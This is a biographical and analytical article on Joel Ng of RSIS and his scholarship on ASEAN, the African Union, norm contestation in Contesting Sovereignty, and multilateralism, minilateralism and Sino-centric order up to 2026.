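# Joel Ng: career and work on ASEAN, multilateralism and digital governance

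## Education and career, from Uganda to head of an RSIS centre

Joel Ng is a scholar of regional organisations. He heads the Centre for Multilateralism Studies (CMS) at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Multilateralism means cooperation among many states under general rules. Ng has written mainly about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union (AU), and about the difficulty both face when member states agree to shared standards but guard their right to run their own affairs.

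ASEAN, founded in 1967, had ten members for most of Ng's career, until Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its governments decide by consensus, so one firm objection can stop a decision. They also follow a norm, or shared standard of how states ought to behave, of not interfering in one another's internal affairs. In *Global Norms in Regional Institutions* (2012), an RSIS commentary, Ng, Walter Lotze and Andreas Stensland traced that norm to the Cold War. They argued that ASEAN and the AU's predecessor both grew out of the security worries of that period, and that most of the struggle over human rights took place elsewhere. The AU changed its rules in the early 2000s and is now formally allowed to intervene in a member state to protect civilians in grave circumstances. ASEAN kept non-interference when it signed a charter in 2007.

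### Degrees and early work in Uganda

Ng holds a BA with honours from the University of East Anglia, an MA with distinction from the University of Sussex and a DPhil (doctorate) from Oxford. His RSIS staff profile lists the degrees without years, and only the doctorate can be dated even roughly. The Straits Times described him as a PhD candidate in International Relations at St Antony's College, Oxford, when it ran his article *Brexit* (2016) in June 2016, and he had the degree by July 2021, when RSIS launched his book *Contesting Sovereignty* (2021). He was an Oxford-Swire scholar and a Tan Kah Kee scholar at Oxford, and in the book he thanks the Swire Educational Trust and the Tan Kah Kee Foundation for supporting the research.

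His career in international affairs began well before that, in Uganda, where he worked on peace, conflict and refugee issues in the non-profit sector. RSIS does not name his employer. Ng wrote in *The International Criminal Court* (2011) that he had worked on the northern Uganda conflict from 2005 to 2007. The government was fighting the Lord's Resistance Army, an insurgency infamous for its brutality. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, unsealed arrest warrants for five of the rebel leaders in 2005.

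Ng came away critical of the court's methods. By his account, the court investigated the rebels but not the Ugandan military, which also faced many allegations of abuse, so the rebels saw the warrants as an escalation. They killed several humanitarian workers and foreigners in reprisal. The Ugandan government, which had referred the case to the court, later tried to withdraw it to help peace negotiations. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, took this as unwillingness to prosecute, which is a ground for the court to act under Article 17 of its statute. The talks collapsed in 2007 with the question of prosecution unresolved. Ng wrote that many local people had come to see the court as one more political actor in the war.

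Part of this is testimony and part is inference from the order of events. Reprisals did follow the warrants, but Ng does not consider the alternative explanation that the threat of arrest helped persuade the rebels to negotiate. Cambodia was then the only ASEAN state to have ratified the court's statute, and the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei were considering it. Drawing on this case, Ng advised them to press the court for a commitment to support local justice institutions before they ratified, since those institutions would remain after the court left. He did not advise them against ratifying.

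### The first RSIS commentaries, 2011–2012

The piece on the court, published in March 2011, was the first of eight short articles on current policy that Ng wrote or co-wrote for the RSIS Commentary series up to November 2012. He signed it as a senior analyst at RSIS and research coordinator for Access to Justice Asia LLP. Much of his other work at the time was on law. He wrote the chapter on Brunei and, with Giao Vu Cong, the one on Vietnam for a 2011 baseline study of the rule of law in ASEAN countries, published by the Human Rights Resource Centre in Jakarta.

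In October 2011, Ng and Barry Desker, then dean of RSIS, discussed the NATO-led intervention in Libya in *Responsibility to Protect*. The doctrine of that name permits the use of force against four kinds of mass atrocity: genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. Desker and Ng argued that its designers had failed states in mind, but that a government that can attack its own people and stay in power is strong. Outside forces are therefore more likely to face a functioning sovereign state than to fill a power vacuum, and the Security Council's resolution on Libya contained no plan for dealing with such a state short of war.

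The same commentary describes how ASEAN's members split over the UN General Assembly's recognition of Libya's new government. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Brunei and the Philippines voted for recognition, Indonesia abstained, and Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar did not vote. Desker and Ng warned that if ASEAN treated sovereign rights as irreducible in all circumstances, it would be unable to handle complex crises in its own region, where most states are small and problems easily cross borders. They did not explain what their "more nuanced approach to sovereignty" would require of a government.

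Ng also developed his comparison of Africa with Southeast Asia in these years. He traces *Contesting Sovereignty* to a project on global governance and regional interventions that he joined about a decade before the book came out, and he credits Lotze and Stensland with introducing him to comparative regionalism. Lotze worked at the African Union (AU) Commission in Addis Ababa and Stensland at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, which published a policy report by the three in August 2012. Their RSIS commentary of that June opens with a puzzle about the AU, which ignored both its human rights commission's condemnation of the Libyan government's crackdown and its human rights court's order for measures against Libya. The AU had done much the same over Côte d'Ivoire some months earlier.

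Ng, Lotze and Stensland explained the gap by distinguishing between accepting a norm and believing in it. A government may sign a commitment because of peer pressure, to keep up appearances or to avoid outside interference, without changing its conduct. ASEAN faced a similar problem with its new human rights commission, which had to deal with relations between states and their citizens without "interfering" in any member state.

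Ng followed that commission's main work, a regional declaration of rights, through 2012. In July, in *The ASEAN Human Rights Declaration* (2012), he described the drafting as a contest between old and new norms. ASEAN's leaders signed the text in Phnom Penh on 18 November, and three days later he defended it in a commentary, *ASEAN Human Rights Declaration: A Pragmatic Compromise* (2012). Activists objected above all to Article 8, which allows governments to limit rights for reasons such as national security and public morality. Ng replied that negotiators had condensed whole sections of earlier drafts, on limitations and on the duties of individuals, into three articles. He thought that was as much as a body that decides by consensus could give. ASEAN's foreign ministers had failed that July to agree even on a joint communiqué.

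He went further and claimed that the declaration would ensure "there cannot be regress". That was too confident, because the declaration is not legally binding, as Ng points out in the same piece, and in February 2021 the army of Myanmar, an ASEAN member, overthrew an elected government. The rest of his defence has held up better because it makes a more modest claim, that the declaration provides a common vocabulary citizens could use to challenge their own governments' definitions of security and morality.

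The remaining commentaries concern Africa. One, from November 2011, is about Chinese investment on the continent, and another, from March 2012, is about the Kony 2012 social media campaign. In August 2012, in *Great Power Rivalry in Africa* (2012), Ng asked why Western criticism of China made so little impression there. China's trade with Africa had reached $166 billion in 2011, against just under $126 billion for the United States, but he put more weight on other causes:

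- Western governments had not shown that democracy and good governance bring growth, so their case remained a moral one, which he called a harder sell in a post-colonial age.
- Much Western aid never reached Africa as money, while China built dams, roads and power plants that African leaders could point to.
- China could direct its state-owned companies abroad in a coordinated way that free-market economies found hard to match.

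Ng also noticed that China borrowed from Southeast Asia in how it sets the tone and agenda at its regular summits with African states, much as ASEAN does at its meetings with larger powers. Few specialists in only one of the two regions would have been able to make this observation.

### Oxford, business and African trade

By June 2012 Ng's byline had changed to associate research fellow at CMS, a post he still held that November. RSIS lists no commentary by him between then and July 2018. The Straits Times called him a former associate research fellow in June 2016, so he had left the school by then. His doctorate accounts for at least part of the gap in his commentaries.

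He has also worked in public and investor relations in Singapore's private sector. RSIS does not name the firm or give dates, but it mentioned investor relations as earlier work in its notice of the 2021 book launch, so that job came before July 2021.

His published work from the Oxford years is more varied than the RSIS commentaries he wrote before and after. He wrote two newspaper articles on Brexit in June and July 2016, the first as a citizen of a small trading economy who found the Leave campaign strange. In 2017 he published an academic article on contested norms in peacekeeping. He wrote most often about African trade. Between February 2017 and March 2019 he published six articles with Densua Mumford on the business website How We Made It in Africa, and in a solo article for Singapore's Business Times in October 2017 he argued that a Singaporean free trade agreement in Africa was a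 matter of "when", not "if".

Mumford also took her doctorate in international relations at Oxford. The African Studies Centre Leiden lists her as an assistant professor at Leiden University who studies African regional organisations, and Ng names her in his book as his most helpful peer and collaborator. Ng and Mumford wrote for business readers. In one article, they wrote that combining the air transport markets of twelve African countries could create some 155,000 jobs and add $1.3 billion to output. In another, from March 2019, they called Nigeria the most significant absentee from Africa's new continental free trade area, since it produced 17% of the continent's output. Both articles concern who joins a common scheme and on what terms, which Ng was also studying at the time in the politics of human rights and intervention.

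### Return to RSIS and the path to head of centre

Ng resumed his commentaries for RSIS on 17 July 2018 with a piece on ASEAN and the Quad, the grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. RSIS lists twenty-two commentaries from that date to February 2025. The early ones range from an American watch-list for currency manipulation to Robert Mugabe's legacy in Zimbabwe.

RSIS does not date his appointments on his profile, and there seems to be no public announcement of them, so the dates here come from bylines and similar descriptions. He may have taken up each post earlier than they show. At the launch of *Contesting Sovereignty* on 22 July 2021, he was a Research Fellow at CMS. By July 2022 he was Research Fellow and Deputy Head of the centre, according to an RSIS note about a China Daily article that quoted him. He was still listed as deputy head in June 2023, on a piece about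 UN Security Council reform for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and in June 2024, on a piece for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers. He has since become Senior Fellow and Head of CMS.

RSIS founded the centre in 2011, the year of Ng's first commentary. An RSIS working paper lists the centre as the newest of the school's six research units. The oldest, the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, dates from 1996. According to RSIS, CMS now has programmes on diplomatic and security multilateralism, economic multilateralism and international political economy. It also runs a training series on trade and negotiation under the Temasek Foundation name. RSIS once had a separate Temasek Foundation Centre for Trade & Negotiations, which it no longer lists among its research centres, so CMS has probably taken over that centre's work.

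The centre deliberately combines research on security and trade. Nanyang Technological University advertised for a research fellow there with a closing date of 31 March 2026. RSIS wanted the fellow to study how geopolitical competition affects trade multilateralism, security cooperation in ASEAN and the wider Asia-Pacific, and the links between them.

The centre is small, with ten names on RSIS's *Centre Staff* page, including a centre manager and two adjunct senior fellows. Ng's colleagues cover fields such as Indian Ocean security, the Korean peninsula and the politics of trade, and one, Jose Miguelito Enriquez, works on the governance of the digital economy. Ng's listed expertise is in norms, regional organisations, the United Nations and international humanitarian law. He teaches a module on foreign policy analysis.

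Outside the school, Ng sits on the Singapore committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), and was already a member when his book appeared in 2021. CSCAP (2012) describes itself as the region's leading "Track Two" organisation, a term for unofficial diplomacy in which participants can discuss security problems without committing their governments. CSCAP dates from 1993 and had 21 national committees in 2012. It publishes memoranda that recommend policy to the region, and one of these, *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect*, addresses the doctrine that Desker and Ng had examined in relation to Libya. The memorandum makes twelve recommendations and calls for regional bodies to play an important part in carrying out the doctrine, consistent with local norms. Ng spoke at CSCAP's general conferences in Jakarta in 2022 and Kuala Lumpur in 2024, and he has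 written for its annual security outlook.

Some of his other talks were closer to official business. In May 2021 he spoke on preventive diplomacy to a study group of the ASEAN Regional Forum, the security dialogue that ASEAN convenes with outside powers. He lectured on ASEAN's political and security work in an Indonesian training programme for diplomats from Timor-Leste in November 2021, and again at a seminar in Dili in February 2024, when the country was not yet a member of ASEAN.

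## Contesting Sovereignty (2021): how regional organisations accept or refuse new norms

In 2012 Ng and his co-authors asked why governments accept a norm and then ignore it. *Contesting Sovereignty* (2021) deals with an earlier stage, when governments are arguing over whether to accept the norm. Scholars of international relations call this norm contestation. Ng wanted to know why the members of a regional organisation accept some norms that would limit their sovereignty and reject others. Sometimes they adopt a norm only in a weakened form, which he calls qualification.

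Sovereignty here means roughly a state's freedom to act, and every binding rule reduces it a little. In Ng's example, a government that joins a regional treaty against nuclear weapons gives up one of its options for defence.

### The comparison with the European Union

After the Cold War, many scholars treated the European Union (EU) as the standard for regional integration and expected other regions to copy it. When the AU and ASEAN fell short, the usual explanation was a lack of capacity, which more development aid might correct. The "norm cascade" theory raised similar hopes for human rights, predicting that liberal norms would spread widely and that governments would come to internalise them. In the book's *Introduction*, Ng criticises this theory for the expectations it created and calls for a fresh look at the role of power.

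Ng objects to the idea of failed copies, arguing that African and Southeast Asian governments knew what they were refusing. They argued intensely over sovereignty while writing their charters, accepting some limits and rejecting others. Weak capacity might explain why a government fails to carry out a rule, but it does not explain these choices well.

Ng also points to what happened after Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016 and the United States pulled out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement. African states went ahead with a continental free trade area in 2018, and Southeast Asian governments kept working on two Pacific trade agreements. Ng's explanation is that both regions had already matched the pace of integration to what their members would tolerate. A simpler explanation is that neither region's organisation had powers close to the EU's, so nationalists had less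 to attack. The two explanations overlap, since hard bargaining was one reason those powers stayed limited.

### Six proposals in two organisations

Ng compares three proposals from each organisation, deliberately choosing cases with different outcomes. The African cases date mainly from 1999–2003, when the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) was turning into the AU, and the ASEAN cases from 2005–2012, when members wrote a charter and then set up human rights institutions. For each case, he examines where the norm came from, who supported and opposed it, and what each side did. He draws on archives, existing histories and interviews with officials.

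| Proposal | What it would have changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "United States of Africa" | One government for the continent, with a single army and currency | Rejection; members created the much looser AU |
| Conference on Security, Stability, Development and Cooperation in Africa (CSSDCA) | Collective responsibility for security, including inside member states | Rejection in 1991, acceptance in 1999–2000 |
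| Pan-African Parliament | A legislature for the continent | Qualification; the parliament became an advisory body |
| Human rights "protection" in the ASEAN Charter | A commitment by ASEAN to protect human rights | Acceptance in 2007, in ambiguous terms |
| ASEAN human rights mechanism | A regional commission and a declaration of rights | Qualification; a consultative commission in 2009 and a non-binding declaration in 2012 |
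| Extension of "ASEAN minus X" | Wider freedom for some members to go ahead without the rest | Rejection as a general procedure |

The Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi stunned other governments in 1999 by proposing a United States of Africa, and South Africa and Nigeria worked to defeat the plan without alienating him completely. Gaddafi received public credit for founding the African Union, but Ng observes that it looked nothing like his proposal. The political scientist Swati Srivastava (2023), who reviewed the book in *Perspectives on Politics*, thought Ng was at his best on moments like this, when an organisation could have taken a very different course. The Pan-African Parliament had been on the agenda since 1991 and passed suddenly as part of the same reform. Some of its first supporters then turned against it, and Ng describes the result as largely a stalemate.

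The CSSDCA offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because much the same proposal failed once and then succeeded. Olusegun Obasanjo, a former Nigerian head of state, put it forward in 1991, but it stalled in an OAU committee, and Libya and Sudan openly opposed it. Obasanjo revived it after he became president in 1999, and the OAU adopted it. By 2003 the AU had absorbed its functions so fully that, in Ng's account, members no longer needed the conference. The second version challenged sovereignty less directly, but Obasanjo now also led Africa's most populous country, and the Rwandan genocide had taken place in between. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of his diplomatic skill from the effects of his new office and the genocide.

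The "ASEAN minus X" formula gets around the consensus rule by letting members that are ready for a measure start without the others, which can join later. An Eminent Persons Group, which ASEAN had asked for ideas about its future charter, recommended radical changes to the organisation's decision-making, but governments rejected them. As Ng recounts in *Extending the 'ASEAN Minus X' Formula*, they restricted the formula to the ASEAN Economic Community, the members' project for a common market, and required a consensus to use it. Any member can therefore block its use. Ralf Emmers of RSIS proposed in *ASEAN minus X* (2017) that ASEAN extend the formula to terrorism and preventive diplomacy, and World Trade Organization members have faced a similar choice over digital trade rules.

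### How the model works

In the chapter *Theoretical Framework*, Ng argues that a norm attracts governments that expect to benefit from it. These governments form a "norm circle", a term he borrowed from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass for people committed to endorsing and enforcing a norm. Governments that prefer the existing rule form an opposing circle.

If one circle is much stronger, the weaker one will probably concede. A real contest needs two fairly equal sides, and the organisation's own rules can produce that equality. Where decisions require consensus, Laos can hold up a proposal as effectively as Indonesia can. Wealth and military strength then count for less, and the result depends on three kinds of diplomatic competence:

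- **Control of the initiative** is the ability to set the agenda and keep hold of it.
- **Mastery of shared norms** means using principles and practices that members already accept to support one's own position.
- **Metis**, a Greek word for practical cunning, is the ability to spot openings for influence and bring other governments into one's own circle.

The circle that does better on control of the initiative, shared norms and metis usually gets its way, though it does not have to lead on all three. In the negotiations over the ASEAN Charter, a liberal circle wanted a commitment to protect human rights and an authoritarian circle resisted it. The liberals could not control the initiative alone, but Ng concludes that shared norms and metis were enough to get an ambiguous commitment into the text. He finds this striking because the Charter's main purpose was economic and there was little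 outside pressure for stronger human rights language.

Ng also argues that a norm's later legitimacy depends on which of the three factors led to its adoption, and that the losing side may reopen the question. In the book's *Conclusion*, he therefore does not see it as inevitable that regional organisations will grow stronger while national sovereignty recedes. According to Fulcrum's *A Review of the ASEAN Charter in the Fullness of Time*, the Eminent Persons Group and the officials who drafted the Charter agreed to disagree on its sensitive parts so that they could complete it. Article 50 allows for a review, but according to the same commentary, ASEAN is unlikely to carry out a full one.

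### The ASEAN human rights mechanism

The dispute over "protection" moved directly from the Charter to the institutions meant to provide it. The idea of a regional mechanism already dated back to July 1993, according to FORUM-ASIA's *ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR)* (2022), a training module from a network of human rights groups. The most ambitious proposal came from the Working Group for an ASEAN Human Rights Mechanism, in which non-governmental organisations worked alongside people from government. Its draft agreement would have let individuals bring complaints, according to a legal resource site at Northeastern University.

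Indonesia was a leading advocate among governments. Its foreign minister, Hassan Wirajuda, had at one point endorsed a Malaysian suggestion to begin with only the states that were ready, which would have applied "ASEAN minus X" to human rights. Myanmar, then under military rule, was the most obvious opponent. Ng also groups it with Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam, the other states that had joined ASEAN in the 1990s.

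Neither side could keep control of the initiative. Article 14 of the Charter required ASEAN to create a human rights body, so opponents could no longer keep the subject off the agenda. But a High Level Panel with a representative from every government wrote the body's terms of reference. Supporters of a strong commission could propose a complaints procedure there, and any opponent could refuse it.

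Both sides could also appeal to shared norms. Governments that wanted protection could cite the Charter they had just signed and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while those that did not could cite non-interference and the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, in which Asian governments had insisted on respect for sovereignty and for national and regional differences. ASEAN members had accepted all of these, so appealing to them could not settle the matter.

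The remaining factor was metis. Srivastava singles out Ng's interviews here because they reveal little-known events behind the commission's creation, including how Indonesia worked around Myanmar. This kept the negotiations going but did not produce a strong commission. In Ng's judgement, neither circle could use its skills decisively, and both knew that the talks might end without an agreement. They settled on a compromise that satisfied neither.

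ASEAN's leaders inaugurated the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR) on 23 October 2009, at a summit in Cha-Am Hua Hin, Thailand. The commission is a consultative body that reports to the foreign ministers and has no procedure for individual complaints. The second phase of the contest, over the declaration of rights, ended in 2012 with the text that Ng defended at the time as a pragmatic compromise. The text included a right to development.

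Each time, leaders issued a political declaration alongside the formal document. Ng reads these side texts as attempts to protect the compromises. In the statement accompanying the 2012 declaration, for example, leaders promised to carry it out in line with the Universal Declaration. This reassured governments that thought the main text too weak, but it did not satisfy everyone. Duxbury and Tan report in *Can ASEAN Take Human Rights Seriously?* that Navi Pillay, then the UN human rights chief, expressly asked ASEAN to meet international standards in both the declaration and the commission's work.

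Ng expected an unsatisfying compromise to lead to further contests, and this has held up. In September 2025, sixteen years after its inauguration, the commission held a two-day consultation in Putrajaya, Malaysia, on making ASEAN's human rights mechanisms more effective. It adopted the summary report only in August 2026 (AICHR, 2026).

### Srivastava's criticisms and Ng's replies

Srivastava called the book important and praised Ng for studying failures as well as successes. In the same exchange, Ng reviewed her book, *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*.

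Srivastava's main complaint was that Ng rarely defines sovereignty, although his title and central argument depend on it. She listed seven formulations from his first six pages, including "states' agency" and "freedom to act". Other scholars have separated these meanings. Stephen Krasner, for instance, distinguished four types of sovereignty, some concerning authority inside a state and others its relations with the outside. Srivastava also found only two places in the book where a state leader explicitly mentions sovereignty. Readers learn that South Africa and Nigeria opposed Gaddafi's plan, but little about what those governments thought sovereignty meant or which part of it they feared losing.

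Ng (2023), in *Response to Swati Srivastava's Review of Contesting Sovereignty*, answered that leaders and diplomats tend to discuss policies and seldom principles, even when the implications for sovereignty are clear. Interviewing leaders was prohibitively difficult, so he had to infer their views from archives and from people who had dealt with them. His working definition was a line between two extremes. The organisation has no say in a member's affairs at one end, where the OAU stood in the 1990s, and full authority over the state at the other, which Gaddafi's plan might have reached. He admitted that "ASEAN minus X" does not fit on this line, because it bypasses a state without giving anyone power over it. He cared more about having cases with different outcomes than about using a stricter definition, which would have left him with far fewer cases.

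This fairly describes the evidence but does not fully answer her. If the diplomats seldom mentioned sovereignty, Ng himself decided that their disputes were about it, and readers need a firm definition of the term to check his decision.

Srivastava's other major objection was that power and usefulness influence each other. Ng says that useful norms spread, but a norm may be useful to a small state only because a larger one rewards those who follow it. She noted that Ng deals with this problem in a single footnote.

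Ng agreed about the footnote and proposed to break the loop by separating the two in time. He takes each government's preferences as fixed at the start of a case and then looks for changes. A government that comes to see a norm as more useful should visibly move to another circle. He wrote that the model explains only that movement, not where governments started. This makes the model easier to test but narrows its claim. It leaves out power that shaped preferences before the negotiations began. A government might also change sides during the talks because a bigger neighbour had pressured it, and to an outsider this could look much like successful persuasion.

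She also thought Ng argued against outdated versions of realism, as concerned only with material power, and constructivism, as concerned only with ideas, and that he had missed recent work on norms that was similar to his own. Ng accepted many of her suggestions in general terms but did not respond separately to this criticism.

### What six cases can show

Ng's design is strongest against explanations that apply to a whole organisation. ASEAN had the same members, much the same capacity and the same habit of consensus when it accepted human rights language in its Charter and when it refused to extend "ASEAN minus X". These constants cannot by themselves explain both results. The same reasoning applies to the AU and seriously weakens the view that either organisation simply lacked the means to copy Europe.

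The cases are much weaker evidence for the three factors. In *Assessing the Model*, Ng checks how well each case fits them and how much each factor mattered in each organisation. But six cases are too few to weigh three factors against one another, and they are not really independent. Gaddafi figures in all three African cases, and all three ASEAN cases come out of the same charter process. Ng also defines metis partly as the ability to bring governments into one's circle, which in a consensus body is very nearly the same as winning. Unless a researcher can identify metis before knowing the result, using it to explain success risks being circular.

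According to RSIS's *New Book* (2021), Ng said at the book's launch that he had found foreign norms did better when states in the region had already tried them than when they were abstract. He also said that outside pressure plays a lesser role in adoption and may be counterproductive. His evidence on the Charter does not fully support this, because ASEAN was under little outside pressure at the time. The case shows that members can adopt a human rights norm without such pressure, but not how more pressure would have affected the outcome. Discussants at the launch added that consensus also depends on timing, which is not one of Ng's three factors.

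## Writing on world order and ASEAN's place in it, 2020–2026

Since *Contesting Sovereignty*, Ng has written mostly about outside pressure on regional organisations, both from great powers that build their own groupings around ASEAN and from an American government that has turned against many international bodies. He had raised some of these concerns before the book, warning in *The Quadrilateral Conundrum* (2018) that the Quad would not win the support of ASEAN states unless it dealt with three contradictions in its revival of the "Indo-Pacific", a term that treats the Indian and Pacific Oceans as one strategic region. In August 2020, he wrote about ASEAN's own position in that region in an RSIS commentary, *ASEAN as Pivotal Actor*.

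### Rival claims to organise the Indo-Pacific

ASEAN officially leads the region's main security meetings. It convenes the East Asia Summit, the ASEAN Regional Forum and a meeting of defence ministers, all of which outside powers attend. According to RSIS's description of Ng's project, the United States and China have grown unwilling to let ASEAN's consensus rule dilute their agendas. They have set up their own forums, such as an enlarged Quad and China's Belt and Road conference.

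In *ASEAN, Chinese and US legitimation strategies over the Indo-Pacific security architecture*, Ng (2023) examined how ASEAN, China and the United States each justify their security arrangements. He starts from the premise that a great power cannot replace ASEAN's meetings simply by holding others. It must also persuade governments, above all ASEAN's members, that the new format is legitimate.

Ng took his framework from Lenz and Söderbaum's *The origins of legitimation strategies in international organizations* (2023), published in the same issue of *International Affairs*. They define legitimacy as an audience's perception that an organisation is normatively appropriate. Legitimacy matters because most international organisations cannot force anyone to comply. They trace legitimation strategies to the demands of the audience, the beliefs of the people running the organisation, or the example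 of respected organisations elsewhere. Ng used these perspectives to classify American, Chinese and ASEAN initiatives. He looked at what each side says (discursive legitimation), what it does (behavioural) and how far it copies forms that others already accept (isomorphic).

The Quad is a good example of the discursive kind. *Contested informality in regional institutional design*, which compares ASEAN and the Quad, notes that the four Quad governments endorse ASEAN's central role in all their statements, although the Quad's way of working challenges ASEAN's model.

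It is harder to tell whether any of these strategies succeed. A government may attend a Belt and Road conference because it wants a railway, so its attendance is little evidence that it considers the format legitimate. Ng and his co-authors made a similar point about norms in 2012.

### BRICS Plus and the equality of states

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa made up the BRICS group until it began admitting more countries in 2024. In *The BRICS plus challenge and emerging hierarchical multilateralism*, Ng (2024) read this expansion as a sign of a more openly hierarchical world order. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whatever its size. Ng argued that this equality was eroding, partly through neglect and partly through the growth of unequal multilateral formats.

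The way countries join BRICS supports Ng's argument. Existing members choose whom to invite, so an applicant's standing depends on the favour of larger states. But states are unequal in the UN too, since the five permanent members of the Security Council hold a veto. Ng allows for this by calling the equality of states "putative" and the new order only "more explicitly" hierarchical.

### The American retreat

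On 4 February 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order cutting American support for several UN bodies, including the Human Rights Council and the relief agency for Palestinian refugees. The order also called for a review of every international organisation, convention and treaty the United States belonged to. Officials were to recommend withdrawal from any they judged contrary to American interests and beyond reform.

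Ng responded on 27 February in the RSIS commentary *Prospects for Multilateralism at the End of the Liberal Order* (2025). He expected "reform" to mean American pressure for narrow advantage, which had little chance of succeeding in organisations that also included China. He therefore thought the WTO had to prepare for an American withdrawal, and he did not rule one out even from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Rising powers had challenged the system from outside, but he thought the United States could undermine the post-war institutions from within because it had created and largely paid for them.

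Ng thought the liberal order was ending but expected international rules to survive it. International law usually has no outside enforcer, yet governments keep making more of it because it helps them deter conflict, coordinate, make credible commitments and give businesses some predictability. Small states cannot manage without these benefits, though a great power may think it can, and Ng looked to regional groupings to keep enough small states together.

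This is a better explanation of why governments want rules than of who will pay for the institutions. Ng wrote that challengers with global ambitions needed to step up as the United States retreated. A year later, in *Sino-centric Multilateralism*, Ng (2026) saw no sign that China meant to greatly increase its commitments.

ASEAN was his example of an organisation built to last. It managed conflicts among its members informally during the Cold War and later added trade rules at a pace they could all accept. Ng considered this formula still sound. It came under severe strain that July, when Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days. The Thai political scientist Chanintira na Thalang, writing in *focus*, a magazine from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, describes numerous deaths, displacement and a sharp rise in mistrust. ASEAN's norm of peaceful conduct had failed to restrain two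 of its members. However, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, brokered the ceasefire through the sort of informal diplomacy between leaders that Ng values.

Ng presented his argument in Brussels, Leiden, Oxford and London in one week in May 2025. On 15 June, Project Syndicate published his article *Multilateralism in a Post-American World*, according to RSIS.

### Good and bad minilateralism

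In November 2025 Ng wrote about minilateralism, or cooperation among a few states chosen for a particular problem. In his essay *Good minilateralism, bad minilateralism*, published in ISIS Malaysia's magazine, he writes that it has spread because formal multilateral bodies handle some issues badly and because governments acting alone or in pairs often cannot achieve what they want. He considers both reasons legitimate.

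Regional trade agreements are his main example of small groups that help. The WTO once disapproved of them because they might weaken momentum for a global deal. After its Doha round of negotiations stalled, they became the main way to liberalise trade further. Southeast Asia also has "growth triangles", such as the one linking Singapore with Johor in Malaysia and Riau in Indonesia.

A small group becomes a drain on the wider organisation when it diverts attention and money from it, turns into an exclusive club or takes over its work. Ng thinks this is most likely when the group's shared problem is a state outside it. He calls the Quad's stated aims of disaster preparedness, infrastructure and maritime security admirable. But the Quad channels resources around ASEAN even when ASEAN members are the intended beneficiaries, and its meetings can produce hostile language about China that would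 be out of place at ASEAN meetings. Ng would be very concerned if alignment with the United States became a condition of access to what the Quad offers.

Ng's distinction between harmful and acceptable minilateralism is not entirely clear. He concludes that minilateralism will inevitably weaken the wider body if it comes from real discontent with multilateralism. Yet he also attributes the recent growth of all minilateral groups to discontent, and the trade agreements he approves of grew out of frustration with the WTO. His examples suggest that a better test is whether the group is aimed at an outsider and whether it takes resources that the wider organisation needs.

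ASEAN had already responded to the various Indo-Pacific strategies in 2019 with the ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific (AOIP), a statement that cooperation in the region should be inclusive and based on dialogue. When ASEAN adopted it, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, warned that it would not stop strategic forces from pulling at individual members. ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, found that most members remained ambivalent about the Indo-Pacific concept.

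Ng criticises ASEAN for not applying its own principles, writing that it "has tended to be firm on the principle but tepid on actual violations". These violations included antagonistic rhetoric at minilateral meetings and aggressive actions in the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several ASEAN members. He wants ASEAN to judge its partners by everything they do. He asks how far a partner serves ASEAN's purposes if it helps ASEAN states monitor their waters but disparages another partner. He asks much the same about a partner that supports sustainable development but acts dangerously in a shared part of the region. He doesn't name these partners, but he seems to mean the United States and China.

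Ng proposes making ASEAN's summits less formal. The association's early leaders were able to settle grave issues by talking because they met informally, and he would relax some of the later formal practices, make room for constructive small meetings and have ASEAN act earlier between summits. In February he had suggested something similar for the East Asia Summit and the ASEAN Regional Forum, with unofficial Track Two meetings to allow open discussion without confrontation. Less formal summits might well produce franker conversations, but they would do less about ASEAN's tepid response to violations, because any public statement in its name would still require consensus.

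### The Dragon's Emerging Order

*The Dragon's Emerging Order* (2026), a twelve-chapter book that Ng edited, is about what he calls Sino-centric multilateralism. The term covers meetings that China created or in which it plays a central role, such as its forums with African and with Latin American and Caribbean states. Ng sees many of them as a practical solution to having projects with more countries than China's leaders could visit. China instead brought its partners together, turning bilateral relationships into multilateral ones.

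Ng argues that China is not replacing the United States. China began building these formats long before the American retreat, and its aims are relatively modest. The resources it has committed fall far short of what the liberal order needed. But its relationships are deeper and better coordinated than Western critics often recognise, so Ng expects attempts to isolate it to fail. He also stresses that China's partners outnumber it at these meetings and have considerable power over regional agendas.

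China's summits remain informal, with few codes or charters. Leaders can therefore negotiate over almost anything, but they may have to keep renegotiating, and no one can be sure an arrangement will last. Much of this was also true of early ASEAN, which may be one reason the summits alarm Ng less than they alarm many Western writers.

Ngeow Chow Bing (2026), in a review of *The Dragon's Emerging Order*, reports mixed results. The chapters on Africa and Latin America describe forums that have developed from symbolic dialogue into more structured cooperation. In other chapters, Alica Kizekova finds that China struggled to gain influence in Central and Eastern Europe because of diverging interests within the region and EU scrutiny, and Su-Hyun Lee finds that much of the money from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure finance, went to projects with limited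 development impact.

Ngeow calls the book nuanced and useful, but more descriptive than theoretical and uneven from chapter to chapter. He regrets that it has no in-depth study of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a grouping led by China and Russia. The gap is significant because Ng uses the SCO as evidence of how little China can achieve through such bodies.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

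He used that example on 24 June 2026, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's inquiry into the future of the multilateral system. Ng appeared alongside Rana Mitter, a historian of modern China at Harvard. The transcript is the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026).

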